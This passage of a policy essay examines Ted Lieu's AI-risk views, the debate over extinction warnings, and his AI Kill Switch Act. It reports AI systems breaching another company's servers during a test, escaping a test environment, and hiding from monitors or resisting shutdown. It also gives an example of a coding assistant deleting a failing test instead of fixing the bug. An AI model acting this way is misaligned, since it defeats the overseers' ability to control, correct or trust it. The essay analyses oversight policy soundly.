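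This is the closest Lieu is known to have come in 2023 to explaining what he thought he had signed, and it misreads the sentence. Lieu treated pandemics and nuclear war, which the statement mentions only for comparison, as the ways AI would do the damage. He was speaking off the cuff between votes, so one shouldn't read too much into his wording. But in his accounts of the world-ending bucket that summer, he likewise talked about weapons and viruses, and never about an AI system that people could no longer correct or shut down.

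The virus example is a case of misuse. Lieu worried that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could teach terrorists to make a virus that causes a pandemic. He said biological weapons are much easier to make than nuclear ones, which require enriched uranium. He also cited an exercise in which Kevin Esvelt of MIT asked students to see whether chatbots could help them design a harmful virus. According to Lieu, they had a way to do it after about an hour. Carrying out such a plan would take further steps, but Lieu said he was working on legislation to reduce the risk. He also questioned whether companies such as Meta should be free to release models like Llama 2 openly, since users can then remove the guardrails much more easily.

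The nuclear example is harder to classify. It resembles loss of control, because people can't take back a missile once AI has launched it, but the AI has this power only because the government handed it over. It isn't misuse, because nobody in the example has to want a nuclear war. Lieu's remedy was to forbid the government to give AI this power over nuclear weapons. The ban would not cover other weapons, or stop an AI system that gained power in some other way, for example by breaking into computers or manipulating people.

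Lieu's description of AI at the Rotary Club fits this narrower view. "It's not a person, it's not sentient. It's a tool," he said, according to the Beverly Hills Courier, and people can use tools for good or bad purposes. This is a natural way to think about misuse, but it is less helpful with loss of control, which does not depend on sentience. A chess program plays to win without feeling anything, and a more capable system could pursue a harmful goal in the same way. But Lieu was explaining why AI need not divide the parties, so he may not have meant this as a view about what future systems could do. By August 2026, he was warning in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) about a model that had escaped a test environment with "no malice".

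Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, the man behind the extinction statement, spoke on the panel after Lieu at Brookings and gave a broader list of dangers, including malicious use, accidents and rogue AI systems that pursue their own goals. He also warned that competition could push companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until people had only nominal influence. For the next few years, he gave accidents and rogue AI a somewhat lower priority than malicious use and competitive pressure. Lieu's focus on viruses was therefore in line with Hendrycks's near-term priorities, but it left out competition between developers, which by his ranking was a larger omission than accidents or rogue AI.

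Lieu was also lukewarm about requiring companies to register their most advanced systems with the government, a measure that might have helped with several of these dangers. When Korinek asked about it, Lieu was open to the idea but doubted that it would reveal much, because so few companies could train such models and everyone knew who they were. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor on the panel, disagreed. She said that the public no longer knew basic facts about the largest models, such as their size and training data, and that a register would let the government impose conditions on them.

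### One model in several buckets

The scheme works best when each AI system has one job, such as running a toaster or steering a car. It works less well for general-purpose models, as Lieu's own examples show. In *California lawmaker Ted Lieu discusses AI regulation and legislative efforts* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2025), he justified the nuclear bill by saying that nobody really knows how large language models work and that they sometimes produce false answers. He had the same worry about AI that fills medical prescriptions, which has to be "a thousand percent correct every time". If an employer also uses the same model to sort résumés, it falls into all three buckets.

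The scheme is consistent if it sorts uses of AI rather than models, because each use can then have its own rule and regulator. This works for nuclear launches, prescriptions and hiring, but not for the virus example, where the danger is the information anyone can get from the model and no single agency oversees the place where it is used. Lieu seemed to see this in 2023, when he suggested that government agencies might order AI companies to build better guardrails. Such an order applies to the model itself, regardless of how people use it.

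Hendrycks's account of competition also raises a problem for the ocean. In it, people first use AI to draft emails, and AI assistants then gradually replace staff. Each step looks harmless by itself, and few people would put an email assistant in the lake. If the danger comes from how much people delegate in total, sorting applications one by one won't reveal it.

### Severity, likelihood and priority

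The buckets rank harms by how bad they could get, not by how likely they are. Lieu said that self-driving cars had killed people and would kill more. No AI had launched a nuclear weapon. A small chance of a vast loss can deserve more effort than a certain but limited one, but only if the chance is not too small. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year. At one in a million, the average is 100. Lieu gave no such estimates. At Brookings, he said that perhaps none of the predicted harms would happen, or perhaps there would be a huge one that nobody had thought of.

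Lieu also did not introduce his bills in the order of his buckets. The facial recognition bill came before the nuclear one. Selvin called the nuclear bill "a particularly urgent priority", but TIME mentioned the two bills together and ranked neither above the other. Lieu seems to have legislated where he could define a problem narrowly enough, whichever bucket it was in. The nuclear bill, for example, dealt with the worst outcome on his list but called for almost no change at the Pentagon.

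Lieu kept the three buckets in his November 2025 TEDx talk. His office summarized them as AI that can destroy the world, AI that can kill individuals, and AI that can cause "a large number of other significant kinds of harm". The last description is vaguer than "harm to society". His tone had changed more than his categories. At Brookings he had warned that overregulating has costs and urged Congress to be careful, but in the talk he wanted a "proactive approach" to all three dangers.

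On the BakerHostetler podcast in June 2026, the former congressman Peter Roskam recalled Lieu's earlier warnings about discrimination, military AI and moving machines that can kill people, and asked about AI companies that train their models on authors' work. Lieu still started with the worst danger, bringing up nuclear weapons before he answered. "My first view is let's not have AI kill us all," he said. He expected Congress to wait for the courts on the authors' complaint.

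## Where others disagreed: distraction, pauses and shutdown powers

Many critics of the Statement on AI Risk object to putting extinction first, as Lieu does, because they fear it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Others think Lieu does too little to prevent extinction, because he would let companies keep building the systems they warn about. His main response to the danger since July 2026, a bill that would let the government shut down AI systems, has also drawn criticism.

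### Extinction and present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres objected to the statement. Gebru, who co-wrote an influential 2018 study of racial and gender bias in facial analysis software, pointed out that some of the people warning about powerful AI had invested billions of dollars in the companies building it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and Torres argued that the movement to build artificial general intelligence uses the language of safety to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalized groups. They also argued that engineers can properly test a system built for a defined task but not one meant to do everything.

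Others called the statement marketing because saying a product might end the world also advertises its power and gets people talking about a future machine instead of the one on sale. In June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar charge in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling*, saying that AI executives' warnings of catastrophe were misleading.

The distraction argument depends on several claims all being true, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each of them. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the hype and investment than talk of existential risk, since it could have both attracted the money and caused the worry. Even if the talk did bring in investment, it would not follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper gives more support to the critics' concern that executives who resist regulation while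 promoting self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

The marketing charge also fits Altman much better than Bengio, an academic, or Lieu, who had nothing to sell. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to Common Dreams. Coxon's resignation makes little sense as marketing for the company. But a sincere warning can distract people as much as a cynical one, so the critics could be right about the effect even if they are wrong about the motives.

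Hendrycks replied to the critics that societies can manage several risks at once. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the public can attend to several AI risks at once. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

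Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, or the size of their impact. Participants in the third study rated all three.

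The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings. The earlier figures for capability come from the first study, and those for likelihood and impact come from the second. Significance is adjusted for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran, since some effects will look real by chance when researchers test dozens of hypotheses.

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
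| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. Only the drop of 0.42 suggested distraction, and the larger third study failed to reproduce it. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The paper's title slightly overstates its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more carefully as showing no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

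The experiments provide little evidence about Congress, because a participant can raise the score for extinction without lowering any other score, but a committee that spends a morning on rogue AI can't spend it on hiring software. Lieu's facial recognition bill alone took his office more than two years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

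Congress may spend more time on other subjects than on either kind of AI risk. After Coxon's warning, Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise complained that the Senate committee responsible for technology, whose top priority was a bill on college sports, had no AI hearings scheduled for four months.

Lieu has tried to do both. Besides the bills on nuclear launches and facial recognition, he introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act with Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, to raise penalties for financial crimes that use AI, according to the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal bills. In December 2025 he defended states that were passing laws on child safety and synthetic media, Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported. But in November 2026, with only weeks left in the session, the AI bill he pressed Congress to pass was the one about catastrophic harm. This does not prove that the others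 lost out because of it, since they might have had no chance of passing anyway.

### Pausing or banning advanced AI

Lieu has consistently doubted that anyone can halt AI. "You're not going to be able to stop it," he told the Rotary Club in August 2023, according to the Beverly Hills Courier. In a CNN interview on 16 September 2026, he rejected a temporary ban on superintelligent AI, arguing that societies have rarely managed to stop a new technology. Raw Story's *‘Yikes!' CNN anchor alarmed by lawmaker's warning about brewing 'apocalypse'* (2026) gives the fullest account of the interview.

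By then a ban had sponsors in Congress. Bernie Sanders, who had backed the Senate version of Lieu's nuclear bill, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would do three things:

- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI
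- pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules
- direct the US to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere.

According to Raw Story, Lieu was asked about a temporary ban. This bill includes both a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so it is unclear whether he was rejecting the pause, the ban or both.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, said that developers think their technology could cause extinction but keep developing it, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise build it first. The case for a ban is that a law binding every company could solve this problem, which no company can solve by stopping alone. That September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slowdown across the leading companies. President Trump rejected calls for greater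 oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in* (2026).

A ban would also apply before superintelligence is built. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that humans can no longer control it or turn it off. By that definition, a law about turning it off would come too late, and only a law against building it would be useful. Casar's model was the Cold War agreements in which rival powers limited weapons that threatened both.

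Lieu answered on CNN that companies should train models to keep obeying people and shutdown orders, "no matter how smart they get". He said anyone who thinks companies will build superintelligent things that can never be turned off might as well "go to Bora Bora and wait for the apocalypse". This is a poor argument against Sanders and Casar, who think companies might build such things and want to prevent it. Their view is fatalistic only if a ban can't work, so his argument depends on his claim about history.

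That claim is partly right. Arms control treaties limited nuclear arsenals without ending them, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Countries could cheat on a ban on superintelligence too, and officials would have to decide which systems it covers before anyone knows what those systems can do. But a treaty that only slows a dangerous technology still gives people time to make it safer. Lieu himself believes that law can forbid some uses of AI, as his nuclear bill shows.

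Lieu also wrote in an August 2026 op-ed that adequate guardrails will become harder to build as models get smarter, which is a reason to doubt his own alternative of training models to obey. If he is right about guardrails, obedience is least certain in the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban. Training may still keep up, as Lieu believes, but he offered no evidence on CNN that it will.

Like Lieu, most leading Democrats showed little enthusiasm for a pause. Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Sanders kept pressing, and on 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" (Novak, *Bernie Sanders Has Had Enough of This Damn AI Apocalypse*, 2026).

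### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous system after companies have built it. On 23 July 2026 he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an AI development platform, during an internal security test.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as posted on Lieu's website, sets two thresholds. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

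Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have 15 days to report any of these incidents to DHS, if it happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
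- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act after an incident, but only in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. DHS would consider measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or going back to an earlier version.

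A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not decide within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company just over the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

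The bill addresses a different danger from the nuclear launches Lieu focused on in 2023. In 2026 he warned of models that "go rogue", meaning that they pursue a goal nobody gave them or resist the people trying to stop them. His earlier examples did not include this kind of loss of control. His remedy has also changed, from restricting the government's own use of AI to giving the government more power over AI companies.

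### Whether a shutdown law would work

The bill might not have applied to the breach at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill has an exception for testing, but it defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as testing in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that an agent loose on another company's servers has left that environment. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and that limit is harder to get around.

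One likely reason for the mismatch is that the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The incident made the bill more urgent, but unless Lieu knew about it early, he did not design the bill around it.

Lieu presented the focus on finished products as a strength, telling CNN that the bill would not slow American innovation because it applies only to models that companies have already developed. But companies test their newest models before releasing them, so the bill may not cover the least familiar systems. The revenue test could delay coverage further. If DHS treats each new model as a separate technology, a model released this year has no revenue from last year and would not be covered until at least next year. DHS could fix this by defining the technology more broadly.

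The bill defines loss of control very broadly for the systems it does cover. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarized the definition as a risky action the developer did not intend, but the bill does not require the action to be risky. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug might qualify. DHS could receive thousands of such reports and miss the serious ones.

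The power to issue orders is narrower than Lieu described. He wrote in his op-ed that the Secretary could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the text requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred". Hiding something from a monitor counts as an incident even if no one is hurt, so the Secretary could still issue an order before a disaster. But the Secretary could not issue one just because a model is capable of great harm.

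This also complicates Lieu's reply to people who say the government already has the tools it needs. He pointed out that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control directive to get Anthropic's two most powerful models taken offline, and he called this a blunt trade instrument never meant for AI emergencies. His complaint is reasonable, because the directive offered no option between inaction and a shutdown. But the government was worried that the models' guardrails were too weak to prevent future attacks, and his bill would not have authorized an order unless a covered incident had already happened.

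A more basic objection is that a shutdown order works only if someone can still carry it out. Semafor noted that clever models can predict that people might switch them off and can take steps to resist. A company can stop the computers it controls, but not a copy of the model running somewhere else. Similarly, an order to the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, would not stop the copies other people are running.

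The requirement to maintain a working switch is more valuable than the power to order its use, because it would make companies prepare before an emergency. But the bill does not expressly require regular testing of the switch. It calls for an audit after a company says it has carried out an order, which would be too late to prevent the damage if the switch were faulty.

Some critics think the bill would do harm. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argued that mandatory switches would cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. One real danger is that a mistaken order, or a hacker who gained access to the switch, could turn off a system that hospitals or power companies had come to depend on. The bill directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and the measures it lists include moving customers to a backup system. A news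 summary that Lieu's office posted in October 2026 quoted critics who called kill-switch proposals "political theater" and said they left liability questions unresolved.

These objections are good reasons to amend the bill, but most don't justify letting companies run powerful systems they can't turn off. The gap before release probably needs a separate law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. That bill could cover the gap if it applies to unreleased models.

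### Lieu's position in late 2026

Lieu was "still freaked out by AI" in July 2026, and more impatient than in 2023. That August he told CNBC that Congress had to pass the new bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and he will have to introduce it again.

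He would do so from a stronger position. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair by acclamation, making him the first Asian American chosen for the post. When he signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, his party was in the minority and could not bring his bills to a vote. From January 2027 he will be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda, although any bill will still need the Senate's approval and, unless Congress can override a veto, President Trump's.
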